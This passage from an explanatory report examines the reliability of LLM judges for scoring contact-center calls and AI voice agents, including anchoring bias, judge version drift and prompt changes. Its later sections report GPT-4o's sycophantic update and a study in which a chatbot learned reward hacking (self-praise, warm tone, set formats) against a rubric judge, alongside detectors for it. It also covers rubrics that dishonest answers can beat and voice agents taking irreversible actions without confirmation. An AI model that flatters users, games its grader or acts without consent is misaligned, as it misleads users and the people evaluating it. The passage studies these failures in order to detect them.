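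### Did the edited calls mean the same thing?

If an edit changes what the handler did, the correct answer may change too. To prevent this, the researchers had Claude 4 Sonnet compare each rewritten call with the original and reject any whose meaning had changed. It rejected 20% of the edits that added religious phrases. Human reviewers then judged about 98% of the remaining edits to be equivalent.

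Claude therefore checked the edits for a test it also took. This could have helped it, because a model is less likely to change its answer between two calls it has already judged equivalent. But Claude also checked the edits to the artificial calls and did poorly on those, so checking didn't guarantee a good result.

Some edits that look harmless add or remove a fact. In one of the paper's examples, a customer has sent money to a scammer. In the original, the handler greets the customer and asks for access to the account. The "overly emotional" version adds that this will help "get your money back", but later in the call the handler explains that the company can't refund the payment. A model that marked the emotional version down for making a false promise would be right, but the change would still count against it in the flip rate.

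The 2% of edits that human reviewers rejected could explain at most a few points of the flip rate. That hardly affects the result for coaching notes, which left the transcript unchanged, but it matters more for politeness, where the excess is only about three points.

### When style is part of the question

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues treat politeness, formality and expressed empathy as irrelevant to every yes-or-no answer. That is reasonable when the question is whether the handler resolved the problem or disclosed private information. But under their own criteria for matching the customer's tone, speech that is "robotic, scripted, or overly formal" counts against the handler, so a model that changes its answer there when the handler becomes overly formal is following the scorecard.

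The style results would be much easier to interpret if reported separately for the resolution and privacy questions. Two-thirds of the questions ask for a judgment about how the conversation went, and style can reasonably affect at least some of those judgments.

The edited calls also can't show how style affects customers, because the customer's lines stay the same. A real customer might get angry with a curt handler or give up before the problem is solved, but the customer in the edited call still says "thank you" at the end.

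The flip rate also doesn't show which style the models passed more often. It is the same whether ten calls change from fail to pass when the handler shows more empathy, or five change to pass and five to fail. The 7.9% for empathy shows that expressed empathy affected the answers, but not that showing more of it helped handlers pass.

If a model did reward effusive apologies, the effect on scores could be large. Suppose a scorecard gives 50 points for resolving the problem and 50 for showing empathy. One handler speaks plainly, resolves 80% of calls, and gets the model's empathy points on 60%. A colleague tells every caller "I am so incredibly sorry to hear that", resolves only 70%, and gets the empathy points on 90%. The first handler averages 70 points and the second 80. Handlers would learn that adding an apology is an easier way to raise their score than solving more problems.

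### How old scores can shape new ones

A center might put a handler's past scores in the prompt to help the model write more useful coaching. If those scores also affect how the model scores the new call, the new score becomes part of the history used for the next call. An early mistake could then influence later scores, even if the handler's work is good.

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues at the communications company Infobip tested the first step in this loop in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026). They had eight models score the same 20 AI-written texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt included a made-up earlier score, chosen at random but always below 4. Seven of the eight models then gave lower scores on average. GPT-4.1's average fell by 0.41 points, and the share of texts that Claude 4.5 Sonnet passed fell by 22 percentage points.

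For GPT-4.1, seeing a failing score mattered much more than how low that score was. This could trap someone just below the pass mark. Suppose two handlers do work worth 4.2, but one got an undeserved fail last month. If the model takes 0.4 points off anyone with a recent fail, that handler gets 3.8 and fails again, and the new fail goes into next month's prompt, while the colleague keeps passing with 4.2. A small penalty would be enough to cause this, but it remains a prediction because Infobip's researchers didn't follow scores over time or test passing ones.

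Coaching notes could create a similar loop. A note that a handler "needs more empathy" may lead the model to look for missing empathy in the next call and write the same note again. The center would then have several notes that seem to confirm each other but all stem from the first.

Including a handler's past scores might make the model right more often, because when a call is hard to judge, a handler who fails often is more likely to have failed this one too. But the scorecard is supposed to measure this call. A center that averages scores over a month would count the handler's history twice, once in the old scores and again through its effect on the new ones.

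### Telling the model to ignore it

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues also told eight models to judge only what happened in the call and ignore the handler's identity, history and style. The flip rate fell by an average of 2.4 points. Llama 4 Maverick improved most, by 4.2 points, while Claude 3.5 Haiku got slightly worse.

The new instructions also told the models to answer "no" whenever the transcript lacked explicit evidence, which could explain part of the improvement. A default answer for unclear calls reduces flips whether or not it reduces bias. A model that answered "no" to everything would have a flip rate of zero but be right only half the time on these questions. The results for the new instructions include flips and scores, but not accuracy.

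Defaulting to "No" can also lower or raise a handler's score, depending on how the center words the question. It counts against the handler when the question is whether they resolved the issue, but in their favor when the question is whether they avoided helping.

Infobip's researchers tried warning models to disregard the earlier score, but this didn't reduce the shift in ratings. In a separate test on the company's own human-labeled data, they showed models a wrong label as if it were an earlier judgment. This changed 10% of correct answers to the wrong label and prevented 48% of the corrections the models would otherwise have made.

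Leaving past scores and coaching notes out of the scoring prompt is safer. A center that wants coaching based on a handler's history can have the model score the call first, then write the coaching notes in a separate step. The center can also remove names, but phrases that reveal a handler's background are harder to remove because they are part of the conversation.

### The case for scoring with language models

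Human auditors also miss errors, as they did on the IRS's tax law calls, and they may know a handler's past scores. With a model, a contact center can score every call on the same questions, including whether the handler resolved the problem, which IBM's phrase matching couldn't measure.

Models are also cheap to run. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (Laskar, Fu and TN, 2026) reports costs of $0.09 to $1.73 per 1,000 requests for models available online. At those prices, asking ten questions about each of a handler's 500 monthly calls would cost $0.45 to $8.65, plus transcription, even if each question needed its own request.

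McKinsey's *AI mastery in customer care* estimates that a largely automated process could be over 90% accurate, compared with 70% to 80% for manual scoring, and cut the cost of quality checks by more than half. It says that one unnamed financial company has already passed 90%. McKinsey doesn't explain how it measured accuracy or who decided which answers were right.

That omission matters because human scores can't confirm the estimate if they are as unreliable as McKinsey believes. Suppose auditors are right on 75% of yes-or-no questions, software is right on 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They would agree on only 70% of questions, so the software would look worse than it is. Taking the majority answer of three such auditors would raise human accuracy to only about 84%. McKinsey would need a better source of correct answers to show that software is right 90% of the time.

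In a more recent test, Laskar and colleagues at the business phone company Dialpad gave 22 models 1,036 service-quality questions about 187 real calls. The models matched the company's stored answers on 73% to 88% of these questions, and on 75% to 87% of 2,938 questions about whether the handler had followed a required step. Most of the models were small or inexpensive, so stronger ones might do better. Dialpad's records also don't document how anyone decided on the stored answers, and some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in those records.

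Nine of the 22 were decision models, which choose from a list of allowed answers and give a probability for each. On these questions, three of the better ones were each right 91% to 96% of the time when they gave their answer a probability of at least 90%. A center could accept those answers and send the rest to an auditor, but it would still need to check some of the confident ones, since up to one in eleven would be wrong.

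A model that is 90% accurate can still produce mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose handlers avoid helping on 50 of 1,000 calls, and a model judges 90% of both the good and the bad calls correctly. It would flag 45 bad calls and 95 good ones, so about two-thirds of its flags would be wrong.

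## Language models judging AI voice agents

Observe.AI and Dialpad tested language models that scored calls handled by human agents. AI agents go wrong in other ways, such as mishearing an order number or canceling an order before the customer has agreed.

*LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) compares three human annotators with two LLM judges, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, on 242 conversations with AI voice agents. The researchers work at Sprinklr, which sells customer service software. The customers were simulated. A companion paper, *MM-tau-p²* (Purwar and Choudhary, 2026), describes the setup, in which a language model plays the customer and other software turns its words into speech.

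Most of the 120 retail conversations were about returning, exchanging, changing or canceling an order. The 122 telecom conversations were about picture messages, lost service or mobile data. Sprinklr tested three versions of the AI agent: p0 knew nothing about the customer, p1 had a fixed customer profile, and p2 had a profile inferred from the conversation so far.

An annotator needed 24 to 36 minutes per conversation, or roughly 97 to 145 hours for the full set. That cost is the main argument for using judges. The people and the judges worked from the same definitions:

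| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Turn efficiency | Fewest turns the task needed, divided by turns taken |
| Confirmation recall | Share of the necessary clarifying questions that the AI agent asked |
| Confirmation precision | Share of its clarifying questions that were necessary |
| Irreversible action safety | Share of cancellations, charges and similar actions that it took only after the customer confirmed |
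| Safety recall | Share of the situations requiring confirmation, such as unclear speech, in which it asked for one |
| Goals after speech errors | Share of conversations with a speech recognition error in which it still achieved the customer's goal |

The next table shows scores averaged over the three versions of the AI agent. "Person" is the first annotator, the study's human baseline.

| Measure | Telecom: person | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | Retail: person | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
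|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn efficiency | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Confirmation recall | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Confirmation precision | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Irreversible action safety | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Safety recall | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Goals after speech errors | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.46 |

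### Agreement near the top of the scale

Singh and colleagues compare people and judges by dividing the human score by the judge's. The ratio stays fairly close to 1 for turn efficiency and confirmation recall, so they treat people and judges as agreeing on these measures.

Ratios are a lenient test of agreement when most scores are high. In the retail conversations, the annotator's turn efficiency score of 0.82 means that the AI agent took about 22% more turns than it needed, while the judges' score of 0.98 means about 2% more. The ratio of the two scores is still above 0.8.

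The agreement on confirmation recall has a different problem. Two annotators gave the telecom agent average scores above 1, as high as 1.13. The measure is the share of necessary questions that the agent asked, so it can't exceed 1, and the companion paper gives its range as 0 to 1. The annotators may have counted every question the agent asked and divided by the number it needed to ask. If so, an agent that skipped a necessary question and asked a pointless one would get a perfect score. One annotator's average for safety recall was also above 1.

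### Who was stricter about safety?

The largest gaps are on the two telecom safety measures, where the human scores were three to six times the judges'. Singh and colleagues define a high score as meaning that the AI agent asked before it acted, so the annotator thought it almost always did and the judges thought it usually didn't. The judges were therefore stricter than the annotator, but Singh and colleagues conclude that people are stricter about safety and that the judges miss safety events.

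The disagreement between the judges and the annotators affects what a company should do. If the judges are right, the AI agent is making risky changes to accounts without permission. If the annotators are right, a company that trusted the judges would add confirmation steps that customers don't need.

The study's explanation is that the judges were inconsistent about handovers. When a customer's SIM card is locked, the AI agent can't unlock it and should pass the call to a person. The judges sometimes treated the handover as the safe choice and sometimes as a failure to finish the job.

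The gap might also come from how calls with no irreversible actions were scored. An AI agent that helps someone fix their picture messages may never cancel or charge for anything. Its score for irreversible actions is then zero divided by zero, and the definition doesn't cover that case. Suppose only 20 of 100 telecom conversations include such an action, and the AI agent asks first every time. A person who enters 1 for the other 80 gets an average of 1.0, while a judge that enters 0 gets 0.2. Those are close to the real figures. This would also explain why the gap is smaller in retail, where 98 of the 120 conversations were about returns, exchanges, changes or cancellations. This is only a guess, but Sprinklr could check it by counting the irreversible actions in each conversation.

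The people and the judges also may not have been scoring the same thing. The judges' figures for irreversible action safety match a row in the companion paper labeled "Safety Precision", a term that paper doesn't define.

The record of an AI agent's actions could settle some of these disputes. Software can check whether the agent canceled an order and whether the customer had agreed beforehand. Such checks can be too literal, though. Purwar and Choudhary found that an exact comparison with a list of expected actions failed an AI agent for calculating "2+1" instead of "1+2". It also failed one for not looking up a product the customer had already lost interest in.

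### How far the annotators disagreed

The judges scored the AI agent much higher than the first annotator did on achieving goals after a speech recognition error. In telecom, the annotator thought the agent recovered and achieved the goal 5% of the time, while the judges' figures were 27% and 32%. But the annotators agreed least on this measure. On average, the gap between the annotators' highest and lowest scores was 77% of their mean score, compared with 15% for irreversible action safety.

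For the retail agent with a fixed profile, the three annotators gave 0.20, 0.65 and 0.26. The judges, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, gave 0.44 and 0.30, so whether they seem too generous depends on which annotator they are compared with. For the other two versions of the agent, all three annotators gave lower scores than both judges, in retail and in telecom. The judges are probably too generous, but one person's scores aren't enough to tell by how much.

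The annotators also struggled to count how many turns the AI agent took to recover from an error. For one telecom version, their averages were 1.3, 4.9 and 2.0 turns. GPT-4.1's average was 0.2, which is impossible if every recovery takes at least one turn. That average may include zeros for conversations without a recovery.

The safety gap holds for all three annotators. Each gave the telecom agent at least 0.78 on both safety measures, while each judge's average was 0.27 or lower for every version.

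The third annotator's retail scores for all three versions of the AI agent are identical to three decimal places on every measure. Scoring different conversations separately would be very unlikely to produce identical scores, so these figures can't be used to check how the versions differ.

All of these figures are averages, which can match even when the individual scores don't, as in Park's comparison of software with auditors. Singh and colleagues don't report agreement on individual conversations, but they report strong correlations between human and judge scores across ten measures in retail, 0.91 for GPT-4.1 and 0.94 for GPT-5. Much of this correlation comes from the count of recovery turns, which is around 2 while the other nine measures are between 0 and 1. Without it, the correlations fall to about 0.70 and 0.76.

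### Judges do better where people agree

*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compares people and language-model judges item by item. Its dataset, UPHELD, comes from the freelance marketplace Upwork. Professional script writers wrote conversations on everyday subjects such as customer service and tutoring. Language models then suggested alternatives to the writers' lines, and five people rated each suggestion on how closely its content and style matched the original and whether it was a reasonable thing to say next.

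All five people agreed on only about a quarter of the items, and the average kappa was 0.33. The table shows how often an LLM judge gave the five people's most common answer.

| People who gave the most common answer | Judge using a five-point scale | Judge answering yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| Two of five | 34% | 76% |
| Three or four | 38% | 80% |
| All five | 63% | 93% |

The judge did better where people agreed, partly because those items were easier. People agreed most on randomly picked replies, which were obviously wrong, and on rewordings of the writer's own line. The answer key is also less reliable when people disagree.

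A center that tests its judge only on calls where all its auditors agree will therefore overestimate how well the judge will do on ordinary calls. With UPHELD's mix of items, a judge using a five-point scale that matched people's scores 63% of the time on unanimous items would match them only 41% to 44% of the time overall.

Sprinklr's judges and annotators gave very different safety scores. The annotators agreed fairly well with each other, so ambiguity doesn't explain the gap. The two groups more likely read the definition of safety differently, and a clearer definition might fix that.

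### Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5

Sprinklr's two judges also gave different scores to the same conversations, which shows what a company would see if it kept its AI agent and replaced the judge. The scores differed most on retail confirmation precision, the share of the AI agent's questions that were necessary.

| What the retail agent knew about the customer | Person | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
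| Nothing (p0) | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Fixed profile (p1) | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Inferred profile (p2) | 0.48 | 0.97 | 0.25 |

With the inferred profile, the human score was 0.492 times GPT-4.1's and 1.934 times GPT-5's, so GPT-4.1 scored the same conversations about 3.9 times as high as GPT-5 did. If a company switched its judge from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 between two monthly reports, the share of necessary questions would appear to fall from 97% to 25%, even if the AI agent's behavior had not changed.

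The judges also disagree about which version of the AI agent is better. According to GPT-4.1, inferring a profile raised the share of necessary questions from 68% to 97%, but according to GPT-5, it lowered the share from 47% to 25%. The annotator saw almost no change. A company choosing a version on this measure would pick a different one depending on which model was the judge.

Singh and colleagues suggest correcting each measure by a fixed factor so that the judge's scores match human ones, but that wouldn't work here. GPT-5's score for the agent without a profile was close to the human score, and multiplying it by 0.95 makes them equal. The same correction would put the agent with an inferred profile at 0.24, half the human score. In telecom, the two judges nearly agreed on this measure, so the effect of switching judges also depends on the type of call.

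An overall score can hide the change. Purwar and Choudhary combine several measures into one number but leave out confirmation precision. For the retail agent with an inferred profile, that number is 0.481 with GPT-4.1 and 0.484 with GPT-5.

Switching judges also affected pass rates. GPT-5 passed more conversations than GPT-4.1 under nearly all conditions, by up to 17 percentage points for telecom voice calls. It accepted most handovers to a person, including some that Purwar and Choudhary thought should count as failures. An AI agent that hands over too early would therefore score higher with GPT-5 as the judge.

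Sprinklr requested the newer judge by the name "gpt-5-chat-latest". Providers can point a name like that at a newer model, so a company's judge could change without the company doing anything.

### New versions of the same judge

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 are quite different models, so smaller updates might matter less. *LLM Judges as Raters* tested five updates by having the old and new models score the same 977 Brazilian student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000.

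| Old and new judge | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain. The 133-point drop was 13% of the scale. On a separate set of English essays, two trained human raters' average scores differed by about 1% of the scale. Human standards also drift, but a team of auditors rarely changes all its scores at once.

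Newer versions weren't always better judges. Nova 2 Lite agreed with human scores more than its predecessor did, but Sonnet 4.6 agreed with them less than Sonnet 4.5 did. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports nine comparisons between successive releases of another model, MiniMax, none of which showed a reliable gain in accuracy.

A company can measure a shift like this only while it still has access to the old judge. The provider of Sonnet 4 ended access to the model partway through the essay study, before it could score the English essays.

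Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, show that comparing average scores can also miss the most important change. They had old and new versions of three models score the same machine learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 scored both weak and strong proposals higher than Qwen 3.5 did, by about a third of a standard deviation on average. A company could largely correct this average shift by subtracting a constant, but many individual scores would still differ from Qwen 3.5's.

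Gemma 4 scored weak proposals much lower than Gemma 3 did and strong ones higher. These changes partly canceled out, so the two models' average scores were close. The changes may well be an improvement, since Gemma 4 was also far better at telling sound proposals from flawed ones. But no single correction would make its scores comparable with Gemma 3's.

Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific explanation for each one, so someone reading its comments might not have noticed. When asked only to list defects, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones. On code reviews, its scores still separated good work from bad, so a test on one kind of task might not reveal a failure on another.

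The new version replaced between 37% and 59% of the proposals in the top 30%, depending on the model. Some of this is noise, since running the same version twice also changes the list. The update added 12 points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

Zhang and Yang also tested the update from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, which made scores stricter by 0.73 standard deviations on their larger set of proposals. If a center's scores follow a bell curve and 80% of its calls pass, a shift of that size would cut the pass rate to about 54% with no change in the calls. Moving from DeepSeek's flash model to its pro model made scores more lenient, so a center can't assume that a newer or larger judge will be stricter.

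### Changing the judge's prompt

A company can also change its judge by editing the prompt. Purwar and Choudhary did this on purpose when GPT-4.1 kept giving contradictory verdicts on locked SIM cards. The original prompt allowed a handover only if it was "absolutely necessary", so they rewrote it to state that a locked SIM justified one. This fixed two of the cases they were tracking and left three unresolved. In one of the three, the judge's output stated that the AI agent had "performed correctly" but didn't count the task as a success.

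Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can also change the verdicts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* compared two equivalent prompts on ten questions, running each 20 times, and the majority verdict changed on several questions. When Zhang and Yang reworded their instructions, Mistral Small 3.2's scores became more spread out, but the rewording had no effect on version 3.1. A prompt that works well with one version of a model may therefore need retesting after an update.

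Some of these changes would have happened anyway, just as scores changed when Observe.AI's models rescored unaltered calls. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of 880 items with two wordings of each instruction, points out that counting changed verdicts doesn't separate changes caused by the wording from those that would have happened anyway.

Deliberately changing a judge's scoring policy can shift scores more than replacing the underlying model. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) told a judge to give top marks only to flawless work and to choose the lower score when in doubt, then had it rescore about 1,500 chatbot answers and 1,500 summaries. Average scores fell on eight of nine measures, by as much as 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing the judge with another Gemini model while keeping the original prompt changed each average by at most 0.07.

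The judge gave summaries the same overall quality score under the strict and original prompts only 26% of the time, but the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.84. It still ranked the summaries in much the same order but scored them more harshly, as instructed. Someone who saw the average fall without knowing about the new prompt could easily conclude that the product had got worse. Rescoring old conversations with known scores would show that the judge had changed.

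Judges can also fail to respond to a change that should matter. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 1,000 health conversations and reversed the meaning of a rubric criterion, so the verdict should have reversed too. It did so in only 16.8% of cases in the part of the test that used Gemma and 32.2% in the part that used Llama. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may not have been true opposites, but that is unlikely to explain most of the failures.

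When a contact center changes its refund policy, editing the rubric may not change how the judge scores refund calls. The center can check by rescoring a few calls that passed under the old policy and should fail under the new one.

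## What happens when a chatbot is trained on user ratings or a rubric judge

When an LLM judge misreads a refund policy, the company gets a wrong score. If the company trains its AI agent on those scores, the agent learns the judge's mistake. Something similar happened in 2025 when OpenAI trained ChatGPT on user ratings.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

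OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. OpenAI trains these updates by reinforcement learning with several rewards, including rewards for correct, safe and helpful answers. This update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

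Changing the weights can make a flattering answer outscore a candid one, even if each reward stays the same. Suppose the candid answer gets 8 points from the primary reward and 5 from users' ratings, while the flattering answer gets 6 and 9. If the ratings count for 20% of the total, the candid answer wins 7.4 to 6.6. At 40%, the flattering answer wins 7.2 to 6.8.

OpenAI published no weights and called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's account includes no test of the update without the ratings, so it is unclear how much of the sycophancy the ratings caused.

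The ratings are informative, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users can rate an answer before they know whether its advice was good, much as LATAM's customers answered a survey before they could try their new booking. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admits that it focused too much on short-term feedback and promises to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

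### Why the tests didn't stop the release

OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. Its offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users suggested that people liked the new version.

That trial was a weak check on this problem because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of ratings. A model that has learned to please raters should get good ratings from more of them, whether or not its answers are better.

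Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They had not been asked to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI went with the good test results over the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The testers were right this time, but OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine, so the case is weak evidence that expert impressions are generally more reliable than measurements. It does show the value of a check that doesn't depend on the training signal.

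OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a fault lasting a few days can reach many people.

The company then said it would block a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the user trials looked good. It also added sycophancy tests, planned an early trial for users who want to give direct feedback, and promised to announce even subtle updates.

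### Separating quality from bias

OpenAI couldn't measure how much of the update's good results came from better answers, because it had no independent measure of their quality. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set up an experiment to get around this problem. They trained a chatbot on scores from an LLM judge with a rubric, and treated each score as a sum:

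judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Averaging over many answers mostly removes noise but not bias, which is whatever the judge consistently overrates, such as length or self-praise. If the average score rises by 0.2, quality may have improved, the chatbot may have learned to exploit the bias, or both. Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as a rise in average bias while average quality stays flat or falls. This strict definition excludes a run in which quality rises slightly and bias rises a lot, although the score would greatly overstate the improvement.

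Nobody knows how large an ordinary judge's bias is, so the researchers added a bias of known size. A first judge scored each answer against the rubric from 0 to 1. A second judge checked for one chosen feature and added 0.5 if it was present. If that feature was self-praise, an answer worth 0.4 that praised itself would get 0.9, ahead of a plain answer worth 0.7. The researchers trained the chatbot on the combined score but tracked the two parts separately.

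The first judge's score is "clean" only in the sense that it contains no added bonus, and the judge may still be biased. Two of the researchers checked the judge by scoring answers from 24 training steps themselves, and their scores differed from its scores by an average of 0.095. That is reasonably close for single answers, but it doesn't show whether the judge erred more often in one direction.

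### Six hacked runs and two that weren't

Wang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to follow detailed instructions and to answer health questions. For each kind of task, they tried four biases, which favored certain words, a warm tone, self-praise or a particular format. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight training runs.

They dated the start of hacking to the step when the bonus raised the average score by about 0.1, which means roughly a fifth of the answers were earning it, and the feature appeared in a substantial share of the highest-scoring answers. The researchers tried twelve versions of these cutoffs and used the most common result. The table also shows how each chatbot did afterwards on a separate benchmark for its task.

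| Training | Hacking began at step | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| **Instructions:** before training | – | 31.7 |
| No added bias | – | 33.3 |
| Certain words | 116 | 27.3 |
| Format | 301 | 27.3 |
| Self-praise | 478 | 23.7 |
| Warm tone | Never | Not reported |
| **Health:** before training | – | 42.8 |
| No added bias | – | 47.4 |
| Warm tone | 68 | 43.2 |
| Certain words | 91 | 44.4 |
| Self-praise | 460 | 36.1 |
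| Format | Never | Not reported |

In the six hacked runs, the combined score kept climbing after hacking began, while the clean score leveled off or fell. A developer who saw only the combined score would have thought training was going well. On the separate benchmarks, four of the six chatbots ended up worse than before any training. The other two were slightly better but had lost most of the gain that training without the added bias produced.

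The table includes only one run per setting, so differences of a point or two may be chance. The losses from self-praise are much larger, about 10 and 11 points compared with training without the bias.

A different LLM evaluator might not have detected the problem. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark where a language model compares pairs of answers, the self-praising chatbot from the instruction tasks scored 10.5, while the one trained without added bias scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that some of the hacked chatbots' habits also raised their scores with this evaluator. The gap is small, but a company that checks one LLM judge with another should test whether they share weaknesses.

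### Which biases a chatbot finds first

Hacking began between step 68 and step 478, depending on the run. Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the first 60 steps, before any run met their definition of hacking. They used an odds ratio to compare how often each feature appeared in good and bad answers. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers.

The ratio was 1.02 for a warm tone in health answers, and hacking began at step 68. The ratio for self-praise was 0.53 on the instruction tasks and 0.57 on the health questions, and hacking began after more than 450 steps. Within each kind of task, the lower the ratio, the later hacking began. If the ratio were unrelated to timing, both sets of three runs would fall in this order about one time in 36.

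The likely reason is that training already favors a feature that often appears in good answers. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, so learning to answer well at first counteracted the bonus for self-praise, but the bonus eventually had the larger effect.

A smaller bonus delayed hacking without preventing it. With the bias toward certain words in health answers, hacking began at step 70 with a bonus of 1.0, at step 91 with 0.5 and at step 133 with 0.3. The format bias spread slowly at every bonus size, apparently because the chatbot had trouble producing the format. When the researchers asked for it directly, the chatbot got it right 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other three features.

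### Finding the hacking in the training records

A developer with an ordinary judge can't look up the clean score, so Wang and colleagues tested whether software could detect the hacking without it. The detectors received the prompts, the chatbot's answers and the step each answer came from. Most also received the combined score.

The simplest detector was a language model that read three answers from each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step separately. It missed the hacking in three of the six runs, and showing it the scores didn't help. A single warm or confident answer can look normal, but a reader who compares answers from different times can see the problem, because nearly all the recent ones have the same feature. Similarly, one very short call in the Israeli bank's records meant little, but thousands of them formed a spike.

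The researchers also built an AI agent that could choose which steps to read, count how often a feature appeared and test its guesses. It found the hacking in all six runs and dated the start to within 20 steps on average, for about five cents a run. Its largest error was 82 steps, on the format bias, which spread so gradually that its start is hard to define. General coding agents also found all six cases, but one dated the start of the hacking in one run 302 steps too early.

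The comparison covered only the six hacked runs, which is an important gap because a detector that always raised an alarm would also have found all six. Wang and colleagues could have included the two runs without hacking to get a first idea of how often the agent raises false alarms.

The agent also sometimes got the cause wrong. One version identified fairly well when the hacking occurred in the warm-tone run but attributed it to answers getting longer. A developer who responded by penalizing length might have left the bias toward a warm tone in place.

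### Gaming without intent

The handlers at the Israeli bank hung up on customers deliberately, but a chatbot can learn a habit that raises its scores without knowing anything about its judge. Training can make a habit more common simply because responses that show it score higher.

Suppose 20% of answers end with a warm remark. The judge gives those answers an average score of 0.6 and the others 0.5. If each round of training makes answers more or less common in proportion to their scores, the share with the remark rises from 20% to 23% after one round, 61% after ten and 91% after twenty. Real training algorithms use a more complicated rule, but the effect is similar.

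A habit can spread in training even if the judge doesn't reward it directly, as long as it tends to appear in answers that score well. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits spread under natural selection. Under the simplest form of the equation, a trait becomes more common if individuals that have it tend to reproduce more. In training, higher-scoring answers take the place of the individuals that reproduce more. In a small simulated example, the reward depended only on an answer's quality, but an unrelated trait still spread when it tended to come with good answers.

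The simulation also shows that training can't make the trait more or less common if no answer has it. This fits the two runs without hacking in Wang and colleagues' experiment. They think a warm tone was too rare in the instruction tasks, and the chosen format too rare in health answers, for the chatbot to discover the bonus. The training score and the clean score stayed fairly close throughout both runs. But the bias was still there, and the researchers expect that the chatbot could discover it with much longer training.

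A chatbot in training also tries many more variations than a call handler can. A handler with five scored calls a month gets 60 scores a year, while a training run of 480 steps with 256 answers per step would produce about 123,000.

The lack of intent makes some of the contact centers' methods less useful. A manager can compare handlers who work under the same rules, but a company may run only one version of its AI agent. The company can instead compare that version with earlier ones, roughly as the successful detector did.

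### Rubrics that held up against an attacker

Wang and colleagues put the bias in the judge, but a rubric can also reward the wrong thing by itself. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, tested this with questions that the supplied evidence couldn't answer. One question called for an exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the evidence included no trials of whether it prevents infection. A language model wrote a rubric with one item that gave full marks for answering 0.0%. An answer that did so scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining that the evidence gave no such figure scored 36.

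The researchers had eleven models write rubrics for 150 such questions. Another model read each rubric and tried to write a high-scoring answer without regard for honesty. A rubric failed if a dishonest answer scored at least as high as the honest one. The best model's rubrics failed on 8% of questions and the worst model's on 26%. Telling the models to guard against overclaiming didn't solve the problem.

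On 45 of the hardest questions, the models' rubrics failed between 36% and 98% of the time. Rubrics based on a detailed statement of what the evidence did and didn't support never failed. This is encouraging because the judge and the attacker were the same in both cases. But the model that decided whether an answer was dishonest used the same statements, which gave these rubrics an advantage. Also, with only 45 questions, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%.

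The failure rates depend heavily on the setup of the model that checks the answers for dishonesty. For one model's rubrics, Qin and colleagues changed only that setup, keeping the answers and scores the same, and the failure rate was 33% with one setup and 67% and 76% with two others. The test also involved no training. It therefore shows that someone who reads the rubric can exploit it, as a call handler with a copy of the scorecard might, but not how quickly a chatbot in training would find the same weakness.

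### When a model learns what its grader wants

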